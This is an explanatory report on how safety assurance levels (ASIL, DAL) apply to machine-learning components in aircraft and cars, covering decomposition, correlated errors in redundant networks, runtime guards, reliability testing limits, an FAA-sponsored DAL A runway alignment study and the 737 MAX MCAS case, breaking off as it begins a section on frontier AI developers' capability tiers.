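Developers have no settled way to prove that an ML model is good enough for uses where a failure could be catastrophic. EASA does not yet accept ML components above DAL C, and ISO/PAS 8800 appears to leave the extra proof for ASIL D to each project's own argument. Engineers can work around this by assigning the high assurance level to a conventional monitor or backup, so that the ML component needs only a lower one. Or they can try to assure the model itself at the top level, which researchers working for the FAA attempted on paper in 2026.

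### Splitting a high assurance level

Decomposition lets two independent elements meet a requirement together, each at a lower level than a single element would need. The automotive rules are in Part 9 of ISO 26262, which ISO (2018) now plans to revise. Parker, Godof and colleagues (2018) reduce them to arithmetic in *A study of automatic allocation of automotive safety requirements in two modes*. QM counts as 0, ASIL A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, and the values of the two elements must add up to at least the value of the original grade.

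| Original grade | Splits that exactly meet it |
|---|---|
| ASIL D | B + B, C + A, or D + QM |
| ASIL C | B + A, or C + QM |
| ASIL B | A + A, or B + QM |
| ASIL A | A + QM |

When a safety requirement is split between two elements, each must be able to achieve the safety goal without the other. Suppose a carmaker splits pedestrian braking (ASIL D) between a camera with a neural network and a radar with conventional software, each at ASIL B. If the radar cannot reliably detect a person standing still, it does not meet the requirement by itself, and the carmaker cannot use the split.

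Engineers have a financial reason to choose B + B. Parker and colleagues use a rough scale on which an element costs 20 units to develop at ASIL B, 40 at C and 50 at D, so two elements at B cost 40 in total, compared with 50 for one at D. But B + B is the split that depends most on independence between the elements, because neither meets ASIL D alone.

A split also has to work for every hazard the elements can cause. In Parker and colleagues' example, an electric braking system has two batteries, and losing both disables the rear brakes, an ASIL C hazard. Grading one battery B and the other A would be enough for that hazard. But this loss also disables all four brakes, an ASIL D hazard, so the grades must add up to 4. The system has six hazards and 11,573 such combinations of failures, too many to check by hand.

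According to *ASIL Decomposition* (2013), decomposition applies to systematic failures and does not lower the targets for random hardware failures. The paper draws on experience of helping to develop the standard and of seeing companies apply decomposition in ways that did not fully match its intent.

Aviation's rules are in ARP4754, SAE International's guidelines for developing aircraft and systems. Engineers first identify a "functional failure set". *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008), a set of FAA conference slides on a draft of revision A, defines this as the function or item, or group of them, whose faulty behaviour leads to a given failure condition. If a single member can cause a catastrophe, it must be at DAL A. If it takes two or more independent members, revision A offers two options:

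- one member at DAL A, with the others no lower than C;
- two members at DAL B, with any others no lower than C.

In both cases, a member needs a higher level if its own failure could have worse effects than its allocated level allows for. *DALculus* (Bieber, Delmas and Seguin) formalizes the allocation rules of revision A and provides a tool that checks whether an allocation follows them.

Revision B, which EASA cites in its concept paper, may not keep both options unchanged. Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained* describes the core development principles as unchanged, but Afuzion's *ARP4754A 🡢 ARP4754B* lists changes to DAL assignment among the main updates. Jama Software also reports that the FAA has not revised the circular that recognises revision A, so the older options still matter in practice.

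EASA's current limit rules out the second option for an ML component, which leaves a conventional member at DAL A with the ML component at C. A carmaker has more freedom in principle, since D + QM would let the ML component have no ASIL. In either case, the conventional element has to meet the top level by itself. The ML component can make the function more capable or more comfortable, but most of the proof of safety comes from elsewhere.

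### What independence has to cover

Decomposition saves work only if the two elements are sufficiently independent. Otherwise, both keep the original ASIL, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains.

"Independence" has had more than one meaning. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) used it for isolation, where the failure of one component does not cause the failure of another. Two copies of a neural network on separate computers with separate power supplies are well isolated in this sense, but they will make the same mistakes when given the same images.

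ARP4754 distinguishes two kinds of independence. Functional independence means that the members have different requirements, so one wrong requirement does not affect both. Item development independence means that engineers designed the items differently, so one design mistake does not affect both. A neural network's training data serve partly as its requirements and partly as its design. If two teams train different networks on the same photographs, and none of the photographs shows a snow-covered runway, both networks have the same gap in their training.

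Automotive engineers use dependent failure analysis to look for shared causes of failure. The analysis traditionally covers faults, such as a short circuit that disables two controllers. Two networks that both fail to detect a pedestrian in a patterned coat have no fault in this sense. *Extension and Application of ASIL-Decomposition and related DFA for AD systems* (2019), an earlier notice of the 2019 paper, describes several ways to extend the analysis to such technological shortcomings, along the whole chain from cameras, radar and lidar to decision-making software.

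### How shared mistakes cancel the benefit

Suppose two networks look for obstacles on a runway, and each misses one obstacle in 1,000. The aircraft is in danger only if both miss the same one. If their mistakes are independent, this happens once in a million obstacles, 1,000 times less often than a miss by one network.

Now suppose that a fraction β of each network's misses comes from images that defeat both, and that the remaining misses are independent. With *p* as the miss rate of one network, the chance that both miss is about

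β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

| Share of misses in common (β) | Both networks miss | Improvement over one network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000 times |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 91 times |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 10 times |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 2 times |

If 1% of each network's misses are shared (β = 1%), redundancy loses more than nine-tenths of its benefit. A third network does not help much if it fails on the same images. With β at 10%, all three would still miss about one obstacle in 10,000.

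Networks can fail together even if no image reliably defeats both. Suppose each network misses 10% of obstacles in heavy rain and none in other weather, and that 1% of obstacles appear in heavy rain. The average miss rate is again one in 1,000. In the rain, let the two networks' misses be completely independent, so both miss 1% of the obstacles there. Over all weather, that is one in 10,000, or 100 times more often than the average miss rates suggest. In general, if the networks have miss rates q₁ and q₂ that vary with the conditions, the chance that both miss is

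*p*₁*p*₂ + Cov(q₁, q₂),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average miss rates. The covariance is positive if the two networks tend to find the same conditions difficult. It can be negative if one does well where the other does badly, which is a good reason to pair a camera with a radar instead of a second camera.

Using different suppliers may not be enough to prevent shared errors. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites a study by Kim and colleagues that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their providers and architectures differed. Language models are very different from runway detectors, and many of them learn from much the same public text. But two aviation companies could easily train on the same public collection of runway images.

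EASA asks applicants to check that items which need to be independent have uncorrelated errors. By the rule from the discussion of reliability testing, supporting a joint miss rate of one in a million for a pair of networks takes 3 million trials without a joint miss. A developer can save effort by collecting images that the first network misses and running the second network on them. If the second network detects the obstacle in all of 300 independent images, the developer can be 95% confident that it shares no more than about 1% of the first network's misses. But those images have to represent the misses that will occur in service, and if the first network misses one obstacle in 1,000, finding 300 misses takes about 300,000 ordinary trials.

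### Why EASA treats the inside and the outside differently

EASA bars level reduction inside an ML component because experience is limited and means of compliance are missing, the same reasons it limits criticality. It is also hard to argue that the items inside an ML component are independent. A filter that checks a network's outputs usually depends on the same camera image as the network, and the engineers who tune the filter tend to use the same data.

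Applicants can still count such a filter's effect when they estimate performance. In one approach EASA outlines, the applicant works out how often the model fails, then analyses how post-processing changes that rate. If a filter that compares successive images reduces missed runways from one in 100 to one in 1,000, the applicant can use the lower rate in the safety assessment, although the network's assurance level stays the same.

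Engineers have more options outside the ML component. Under ARP4754B, they allocate assurance levels from the aircraft down to each ML component, and they can assign different levels to ML components in the same system. They can also add the output monitors and conventional backups that EASA allows as safety risk mitigation. This appears to allow a function whose failure would be catastrophic to combine a conventional member at DAL A with an ML component at DAL C, although EASA does not work through such a case.

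A monitor can also check the inputs to detect when the component is outside its operational design domain. This can be fairly simple for a component with a few numerical inputs, such as speed and altitude, because an engineer can set limits for each. EASA warns that it can be much more complicated for images, where the monitor may itself have to be a trained model.

### Guards, monitors and backups

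Long before the current interest in ML, engineers were using conventional software to supervise controllers they could not fully verify. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes the best-known design, Simplex, in which an advanced controller operates only while a trusted decision module can keep the system safe or hand control to a verified fallback. A later version, Black-Box Simplex, works with controllers whose internals are unavailable. It suits neural networks because the decision module only has to check what the controller is about to do.

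The decision module must act while the fallback can still recover. Suppose an ML planner controls a car's speed, and the fallback is a conventional emergency brake. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary truck, switching takes 0.3 seconds, and the brake slows the car by 6 metres per second every second. The car covers 6 metres during the switch and 33 metres while braking. The module must therefore switch to the brake when the truck is about 40 metres away, even if the planner was about to steer around it safely. A cautious module will sometimes interrupt good decisions, and engineers may be tempted to make it less cautious.

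*A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* (2025) adds that it can be difficult to switch between the AI system and the trusted one quickly and smoothly. A car that brakes hard on a wet bend because its guard has switched controllers may create a new hazard. Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the planner, since the car could alternate between the two controllers if the planner keeps crossing the guard's limit.

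Bloomfield and Rushby make the general argument for this approach. As Tan summarises it, if engineers can provide only weak assurance for a component, such as one that uses ML, they should compensate in the architecture, for example by adding a strongly assured guard that checks the component at runtime or a diverse secondary system.

A simple guard has a mathematical advantage over a second model. Nobody expects a neural network to be free of errors, so the value of a second one depends on where its errors fall. A short program that compares two numbers may well have no errors at all. Suppose reviewers are 99.9% confident that a guard is perfect, and the ML component fails once in 1,000 uses. Even if an imperfect guard failed every time the ML component did, the chance of an unsafe failure would be at most

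P(guard imperfect) × P(component fails) = 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶.

This calculation holds however the errors are correlated, because it assumes the worst possible correlation. It does depend on the reviewers' confidence, which is a judgement and not a measured frequency. Formal proof and DAL A development can support that judgement much better for 200 lines of conventional code than for an image-recognition network.

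A "perfect" guard must also check the right thing. Tan distinguishes between whether a checker applies its specification correctly and whether that specification captures what people need. In the truck example, the guard could calculate the stopping distance exactly as specified and still fail if the specification didn't allow for ice.

The approach depends on a simple check, and some functions have none. *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks* points out that engineers cannot rigorously characterise how an AI system should respond when its inputs or outputs are sensory data or language. The emergency brake works because radar can measure the distance to a truck without recognising it as one. But to judge whether a shape beside the road is a child about to run out, a guard would have to recognise children, which would take much the same ML as the component it guards. Engineers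 can instead use a coarser rule, such as driving slowly past anything the size of a child, but the car will then often slow down for litter bins.

A guard also needs something safe to switch to. A car can usually stop, and a crew can take over from a cockpit aid. But an aircraft with no pilot on board that is still moving fast after touchdown has to keep steering, so switching off a faulty steering system is also dangerous.

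### Assuring the model at DAL A

In July 2026, the FAA's research centre published a study of an ML component serving a function of the highest criticality. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) considers a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. Most of the researchers work for GE Aerospace, and the study does not represent FAA policy.

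The aircraft has a camera on its nose and one on each wing. Each feeds its own perception unit, where a filter blocks unusual images and a neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle of its nose. The flight management system combines the three sets of estimates with other sensor information and sends steering commands to the autopilot. The researchers consider a version that a pilot can override and a version with no pilot (EASA's Level 3B). They classify both losing the steering and steering wrongly as catastrophic in either version, so the system is DAL A throughout.

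The argument uses the Overarching Properties, three properties that a product must have to count as safe. The FAA and NASA are considering them as a basis for approving software that does not fit existing standards.

| Property | What the developer must show | What this involves for a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defined behaviour correctly and completely captures the desired behaviour | Suitable requirements and training data |
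| Correctness | The product does what the definition requires in foreseeable operating conditions | Sound training, and tests on separate data, both after training and on the target computer |
| Innocuity | Anything in the product that the definition does not require has no unacceptable impact | A response to every way in which the network could contribute to a hazard |

Each property is the conclusion of a short argument, and the developer has to support every premise with evidence. The developer can still use existing standards such as DO-178C for the conventional parts of the aircraft.

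Innocuity is the hardest to show. Because a reviewer cannot trace a network's weights to requirements and then check the ones that trace to none, Paul and colleagues start from the hazards. They work down from the aircraft to the perception units and then to the networks, listing how each could fail. They count a wrong answer as a failure condition if it can contribute to a hazard, even though occasional wrong answers are normal for a trained model. They argue that if the safety assessment lists every failure condition and some requirement mitigates each one, no part of the network can have an unacceptable impact.

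In earlier work, Paul and colleagues applied a similar argument to a DAL D system. Moving to DAL A exposed a gap, because nothing inside the perception unit can reveal when a network gives a wrong answer to an ordinary image it has never seen. They therefore changed the Innocuity argument to allow mitigation further downstream, and required the flight management system to announce a failure if all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles. So although the study set out to assure the ML at the top level, part of its argument rests on redundancy and a conventional check.

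### How far the runway study gets

Paul and colleagues show that engineers can link a hazard to the aircraft to a specific weakness in a network, and then to a requirement that addresses it. For example, small distortions in the input might mislead a network into steering the aircraft off the runway, so they require the training data to include all known variations of the input except deliberate attacks. They treat the quality of this requirement as outside the scope of the study. Because the requirement covers only known variations, one that nobody thought of could still cause an accident.

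The voting rule has the same weakness as the two obstacle detectors, because if all three networks make a similar mistake, their estimates agree and the system gives no warning. The example requirements do not call for different network designs or training data, and the study describes only one selected model. Placing the cameras in different locations helps if a bird hits one of them, but darkness affects all three.

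The study's model was trained on about 179,000 simulated images of one runway, covering mornings, afternoons, nights and overcast days. Its error on test images was between 2.7 and 3.7 in the three daytime conditions and 15.7 at night. This score adds squared errors in metres and degrees, so it does not translate directly into a distance from the centre line. It also gives little indication of how often the network is dangerously wrong. An alternative measure is the "exceedance rate", which is how often the error is above a set threshold. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026) proposes it for a helicopter's runway alignment system.

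Even when the three networks do disagree, the aircraft may not be safe. An aircraft that rolls at 30 metres per second with its nose 2 degrees off line drifts about a metre sideways every second. The requirement does not give a cycle time. Ten cycles take half a second at 20 cycles per second, but 10 seconds at one image per second, the rate at which the researchers collected their data. After the announcement, a pilot might take over if the aircraft has one. Without a pilot, the system has detected that its steering is wrong and now has no reliable steering, and the study classifies both conditions as catastrophic. Paul and colleagues present redundancy as a simple illustration and leave the response open.

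A conventional source of information would probably help more than a third network. The runway's direction is on the chart, so a compass could reveal a large error in the estimated angle, and precise satellite navigation could check the distance from the centre line. Neither instrument would make the same mistakes as a camera at night. They might not be accurate enough to steer by, but a guard only needs to detect when the networks are badly wrong. To continue without a pilot, the aircraft would also need a backup that can steer it to a stop.

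The completeness of the failure list is another difficulty. The Innocuity argument works only if the list includes every relevant failure condition, and Paul and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to prove for systems in the real world. They also leave several practical questions for further research:

- how to define an unusual image well enough to build the input filter;
- how to estimate a network's probability of failure, as engineers do for ordinary sensors;
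- how to test efficiently whether data represent complex operating conditions;
- how to detect a network's failures reliably while the aircraft is operating;
- whether the arguments can include some explanation of how the model works.

These questions concern much of the evidence needed to support the premises. The study provides the structure of a safety case for a DAL A network, but most of the evidence has yet to be produced. This fits its aim of testing the argument rather than certifying a product. When the researchers chose among four possible systems, they gave the maturity of existing verification evidence a weight of zero.

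The Overarching Properties also do not specify how assurance at DAL A differs from assurance at DAL D. The premises are the same at every level, and the developer has to write a plan that is rigorous enough for the DAL and states how much independent checking to do. DO-178C defines the difference for conventional software in its lists of objectives, but for a neural network under the Overarching Properties, the applicant and the authority would have to agree on it themselves.

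## How well does an assurance level track real safety?

An assurance level records how carefully people specified, built and checked a component. It is a good guide to safety only if more careful work leads to fewer dangerous failures and the engineers gave the function the right grade. The most direct check would be to measure how often the finished component fails. Developers can do this for some ML components at the lower levels, but the testing needed becomes impractical as the targets get stricter.

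### From a safety objective to a miss rate per image

In Pai's taxiing example, the ML component is allowed to miss a "No Entry" sign about once in 5,000 times (2 × 10⁻⁴). That target covers the whole component, but the people who train the neural network need a limit for single images, and Pai shows how to derive that limit from the target.

At 30 knots, the highest taxiing speed in the example, the aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes. The component has to recognise a sign from up to 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for it to decide. It uses twelve images and confirms a sign if the network finds one in at least six of them, so it misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more. If the network misses each image with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of this is

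P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(12 − i), for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. The result reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when *p* is about 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1 to leave a margin, and at that rate the component misses about one sign in 20,000. A network that misses one image in ten can therefore be good enough.

The limit depends on the choice of six images. An earlier assessment of the same system required only five and let the network miss 19% of images. By Pai's formula, that component would miss about four signs in 10,000, twice the target. A lower threshold also makes false alarms more likely, since it takes fewer mistaken detections to raise one. Pai leaves out false alarms and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic. The method also assumes that the camera works, the data is uncorrupted and nothing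 else in view resembles the sign.

The most important assumption is that misses are independent. Successive images in a video, such as the landing aid's, are nearly alike, so misses tend to cluster. Each of the three networks below misses 10% of images.

| Where the misses fall | Signs the component misses | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| At random, on 10% of images of every sign | 1 in 20,000 | A quarter of it |
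| On half the images of one sign in 100, and 9.6% of images of the others | 1 in 260 | About 20 times too many |
| On every image of one sign in ten, and no others | 1 in 10 | 500 times too many |

Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, but replies that the formula serves only to set requirements. The developer must then verify those requirements, including the component's own target, on realistic sequences in which the misses are correlated. This is a fair answer, but it makes the limit for single images mainly a design aid, and most of the safety evidence has to come from whole encounters with signs.

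Testing single images may also take only about a quarter fewer encounters than testing the whole component. Suppose the network misses 10% of test images, and a developer wants to show that its true miss rate is below 12.4%. Pai allows half of the difference as a margin of error and accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance of being misled. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes 26,393 independent images, and the same number of encounters if only one image per encounter counts as independent. Testing the whole component directly at the same confidence would take about 34,500 encounters with no misses. Pai notes that less pessimistic formulas would require fewer images, if their assumptions hold.

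The independence assumption also makes a stricter target look easier to meet than it is. If the engineers reclassified the missing warning from minor to major, the component's target would become 100 times stricter, but the limit on the network's miss rate would only fall from 12.4% to about 6%. If misses are correlated, halving the average miss rate might barely reduce how often the warning is missing. The developer would have to find the conditions in which the network fails repeatedly and correct its behavior in them.

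### How many failure-free hours a claim needs

The earlier rule for reliability testing requires about 3/λ hours without a failure for 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most λ per hour. The table applies this rule to aviation's probability targets. The last column assumes 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Severity class | Target per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one machine | Time for the fleet |
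|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 9 hours |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 5 weeks |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 10 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 1,000 years |

A single failure during the test would raise the last requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

Developers can reach the targets for minor and major conditions, at least with a large test programme. These classes normally lead to DAL D and C, the only levels at which EASA now accepts ML in aircraft. EASA gives other reasons for its limit, but the limit roughly matches the point beyond which measurement can no longer show that a component meets its target.

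In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined the usual ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testing it would take more than a million years on average to produce the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

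Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement does not shorten the testing enough. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program's chance of failing on any one input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Combining several versions of a program does not help either, because testers would have to show that the versions rarely fail together, which takes just as long.

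Faster testing helps only with systems that receive inputs infrequently. Suppose each test takes a tenth of a second. A flight control program that reads its inputs ten times a second would need over a million years of testing, but a program that receives one input a day would need about 16 months. The sign detector is closer to the second program, because it encounters about two signs per flight and a computer can replay recorded encounters quickly. The remaining difficulty is collecting enough independent, correctly labelled encounters that represent the airports where the aircraft will taxi.

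Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by considering how likely a program is to keep running after *t* hours without failing. With no other evidence about the program, the chance that it will run for another *s* hours without failing is about t / (t + s). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of completing the next 1,000 and about one chance in a million of completing a billion. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* describes the levels of reliability that people can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

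All these calculations assume that the test conditions match those in service. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes several ways this assumption can fail. A camera mounting can loosen and vibrate, the fog can be thicker than the designers expected, or a company can train a model on daytime images and use it at night. A model can also have gaps inside its operational design domain, for example if the training data contain too few examples of a rare traffic sign.

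Hodge and colleagues point out that environments become less predictable as autonomy increases. Measured error rates are therefore least reliable for the systems with the fewest people watching them.

### What generalisation bounds add

EASA's objective LM-04 asks for a bound on how much worse a model could do on new data than on its training data. Some bounds are easy to calculate. If a network's weights occupy *b* bits of memory, training could have produced at most 2^b different networks. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the error rate on *n* independent training images and the true error rate is then no more than

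√((b · ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n)).

With a million training images, δ = 5% and 8-bit weights, the gap is at most 5.3 percentage points for a network with 1,000 weights, which is informative. For a network with 10 million weights, the bound of 527 percentage points is correct but useless, because no error rate can exceed 100%. The large network may work very well on new images, but we can't tell that from this calculation.

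More sophisticated bounds depend on how training works or which weights it produced. EASA commissioned MLEAP, a two-year research project, to try several of them, along with methods for checking data and robustness. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out. EASA's final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), covers three applications: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage on aircraft, and collision avoidance with ACAS Xu.

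The executive summary of EASA's *MLEAP* reports that generalisation bounds were precise for moderately sized networks, which the consortium took as a reason for confidence that the behaviour seen in testing would persist. The results for deep neural networks were inconclusive. The summary also warns that some measures based on the size of a network's weights can improve as generalisation gets worse.

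This makes LM-04 hardest to satisfy for large image and speech models, where developers most want to use ML. Applying the objective more strictly would not help, because even a thorough check by a second person cannot make an inconclusive bound conclusive.

The simpler bound from separate test data avoids this problem because its margin does not depend on the size of the network. But neither kind of bound suits very rare failures. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 18 billion images to reduce the margin to 10⁻⁵, whereas 300,000 trials without a failure would support a failure rate of 10⁻⁵. Developers therefore do better to count failures of the whole function than to estimate the network's error rate ever more precisely.

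The consortium had similar trouble assessing data. It identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative, and no tool it tested could isolate even some of them. The methods helped to organise an assessment, but experts still had to interpret the results. The data quality experiments on speech gave no helpful results.

The MLEAP report also questions what a figure such as 95% accuracy, the damage-detection project's target, means. Its safety value depends on which errors make up the other 5%. Missing shallow dents may matter little, but missing lightning strikes near a fuel tank could be seriously dangerous, even if the accuracy score is the same.

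The consortium found that current methods can mostly prove robustness properties only near particular inputs. It suggests that expert judgement and field trials, which give less confidence than formal or statistical methods, may be acceptable for low-criticality applications. This is sensible because mistakes matter less in those applications. At high criticality, though, the stronger methods may not work on the model in question.

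### Do stricter levels produce fewer faults?

When nobody can measure the failure rate, people have to rely on the belief that stricter methods lead to safer products. IEC 61508, a safety standard used in many industries, makes this belief almost explicit. Its safety integrity levels (SILs) run from 1 to 4, and each pairs a range of failure rates with a set of recommended techniques. For functions that operate continuously, the SIL 4 range is one dangerous failure per 100 million to one billion hours.

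In *Safety Integrity Levels – Theory and Problems* (2000), British safety consultant Felix Redmill argued that following the techniques for SIL 4 does not show that a product meets the SIL 4 failure rate, because nobody has established that the techniques produce it. He also objected that standards derive their levels in different ways, so two products with the same SIL may not be equally safe.

IEC 61508 does not close this gap with testing. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the standard highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4 software, while another acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because its committee did not trust the available methods. Redmill's criticism therefore applies less directly to aviation, which assigns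 software a DAL without claiming a failure rate, but it is still reasonable to ask what the extra work at a higher level achieves.

*Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) reports a direct comparison for conventional software, using code from British military aircraft that included flight control, engine control and fuel management programs. Analysts examined the code without running it and counted anomalies, such as variables that a program reads before they have been given a value. They found no significant difference between Level A and Level B code, although Level A required more extensive testing. They also found surprising amounts of dead code, which never runs, at both levels.

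The programming language mattered much more. Code in C averaged between 26 and 167 anomalies per thousand lines, compared with 25 for Ada and 4 for SPARK, a restricted version of Ada that suits mathematical analysis. About 1% of all anomalies had safety implications. If that share holds for every language, a program of 100,000 lines would have between 26 and 167 safety-related anomalies in C and about four in SPARK.

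This is evidence against the levels, but it is weaker than it may seem. German gives no separate figures for Levels A and B, so a reader cannot tell how large a difference the analysts could have missed. Level A programs may also have been harder to write, so equal anomaly rates could reflect better work at that level. The extra testing at Level A may have removed faults that static analysis does not look for. The comparison also covers two neighbouring levels with very similar objectives. German does not compare D with C, where the step between neighbouring levels is largest.

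German's results still suggest that particular methods can matter more than total effort. For trained models, the equivalent of choosing SPARK might be choosing a network small enough for a solver to verify. A company could do that at any assurance level, and it might improve safety more than having a second person repeat the tests on a larger network.

Experiments cannot show how well the highest assurance levels track real safety. Butler and Finelli point out that researchers can compare development methods only where the programs fail often enough to observe. If one method produces programs that fail once every million hours and another produces programs that fail once every billion, no affordable experiment will distinguish them. Even at the lower levels, comparisons for ML will have to wait until regulators have approved enough ML components.

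### Why careful work might still justify confidence

In *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), Strigini and Povyakalo give a better defence of assurance levels than the claim that each one produces a particular failure rate. Rigorous development can make a program more likely to have no dangerous faults, and a program without faults never fails, however long it runs.

Suppose reviewers are 90% confident that a program is free of dangerous faults, and it then runs for *t* hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another 10*t* hours without one is at least about 93%, whatever its failure rate would be if the reviewers are wrong. The earlier formula, which uses only the test as evidence, gives about 9%. On this view, a higher assurance level is worth having if it raises the reviewers' initial confidence, and nobody needs to test for 3 billion hours.

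The 90% is a judgement, like the confidence in a simple guard, and reviewers may turn out to be overconfident. But they are judging something that development work can plausibly affect.

This defence mostly fails for trained models, because nobody expects them to be free of errors. It can still apply to the conventional code that runs the network, or to a small network for which a solver has proved every relevant property. For a large network, the developer has to rely on a measured error rate and on the rest of the system preventing mistakes from becoming dangerous. Full compliance with an assurance level is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a large ML component than for a conventional program at the same level.

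### What the service record can support

Defenders of DO-178C can also point to decades of flying. By the usual account, investigators have not attributed any fatal airliner accident to certified software that failed to meet its requirements, even though airliners depend on software for flight control, engines and displays.

Flight experience provides limited statistical evidence of safety. If 10,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for ten years, they accumulate 300 million hours. If no dangerous failures occur, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one per 100 million hours, which is still ten times the maximum rate allowed for catastrophic conditions. This conclusion holds only if every aircraft ran the same program and nobody changed it during that time.

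A fault can stay hidden through millions of flight hours. In 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 twice pitched nose-down over Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that an algorithm in the flight control computers could not handle a particular pattern of false readings from a faulty data unit. The bureau knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister aircraft, the A340. Every one of these aircraft carried the flaw, yet anyone who had judged the algorithm by its record up to that flight could have supported a failure rate of about one in 10 million hours.

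The airliner safety record also reflects much more than assurance levels. Airliners have redundant computers, trained pilots and manufacturers that investigate small incidents to prevent larger ones. There is no comparison fleet with Level D software in its flight controls, so we cannot tell from the record how much of the safety comes from the extra objectives at Level A. The record is still a good reason to keep the whole arrangement for conventional software. Redundant computers and pilots can also protect against failures of an ML component, but the record contains little evidence on whether learning assurance works.

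The record also depends on what people count as a software failure. If software correctly implements a dangerous requirement, they usually do not count it as one, even though passengers are still in danger.

### When engineers grade the function too low

The best-known recent example is the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX. MCAS was conventional software with no ML. When a sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, false readings from one sensor activated it repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

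In its final report on the Lion Air accident (2019), Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that Boeing had classified unintended operation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure condition. Boeing therefore did not have to carry out the more rigorous failure analyses required for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. The committee also found that wrong assumptions about how crews would respond had made it seem acceptable for MCAS to rely on a single sensor.

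The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) examined those assumptions in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance*. Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it had not simulated the sensor failure that could cause the movement. In the accidents, the false readings also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with airspeed and altitude alerts, so the crews had a harder problem to diagnose than the simulator pilots did.

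The MCAS software did what its requirements specified, so developing the code more rigorously would not have prevented the crashes. Classifying the failure condition as more severe could have prevented them by forcing a different design. A sensor that gives false readings once in 100,000 hours might meet the target for a major condition, but it would miss the target for a hazardous one by a factor of 100. If Boeing had classified the condition as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have excluded the single-sensor design, however reliable the sensor was. The version of MCAS that the FAA approved in 2020 compares two sensors and activates only once per event.

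Boeing had also made MCAS more powerful during development. One activation could at first move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees, and in the final version by 2.5 degrees at low speed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, found in 2019 that MCAS was not evaluated as a complete, integrated function in the certification documents, and that the FAA had not been sufficiently aware of how it worked. A classification that was reasonable for the weaker version should have been reviewed again when the design changed, preferably by someone outside the project.

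The same mistake can happen with ML components. The "minor" grade for a missing "No Entry" warning assumes that pilots will see the sign themselves. A team could test this assumption in a simulator with the warning switched off. If many pilots missed the sign, the severity class would be wrong, and so would the DAL, the target of one miss in 5,000 and the 10% limit for the network, even if every later calculation was correct.

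A wrong grade can also stay in place after the first accident. In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the 737 MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody corrected MCAS. The agency let the aircraft keep flying with new instructions for pilots while Boeing worked on the software, and a second 737 MAX crashed three months later.

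## What do frontier AI developers and laws grade, and what does each tier require?

Frontier AI developers also tie stricter safeguards to higher grades, but they grade a model's capabilities rather than a function's criticality, because a general-purpose model has no fixed function when its developer trains it. The same model may draft a wedding speech for one user and look for security flaws for another. Developers therefore test for the most dangerous things a model could do by itself or help someone do, and attach safeguards to each capability tier.

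Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish such a scheme. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies, eight of which set conditions for halting their development plans. The companies wrote these policies themselves and can change them. The European Union and California have added legal tiers based mainly on the amount of computing used to train a model.

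### Anthropic's four thresholds

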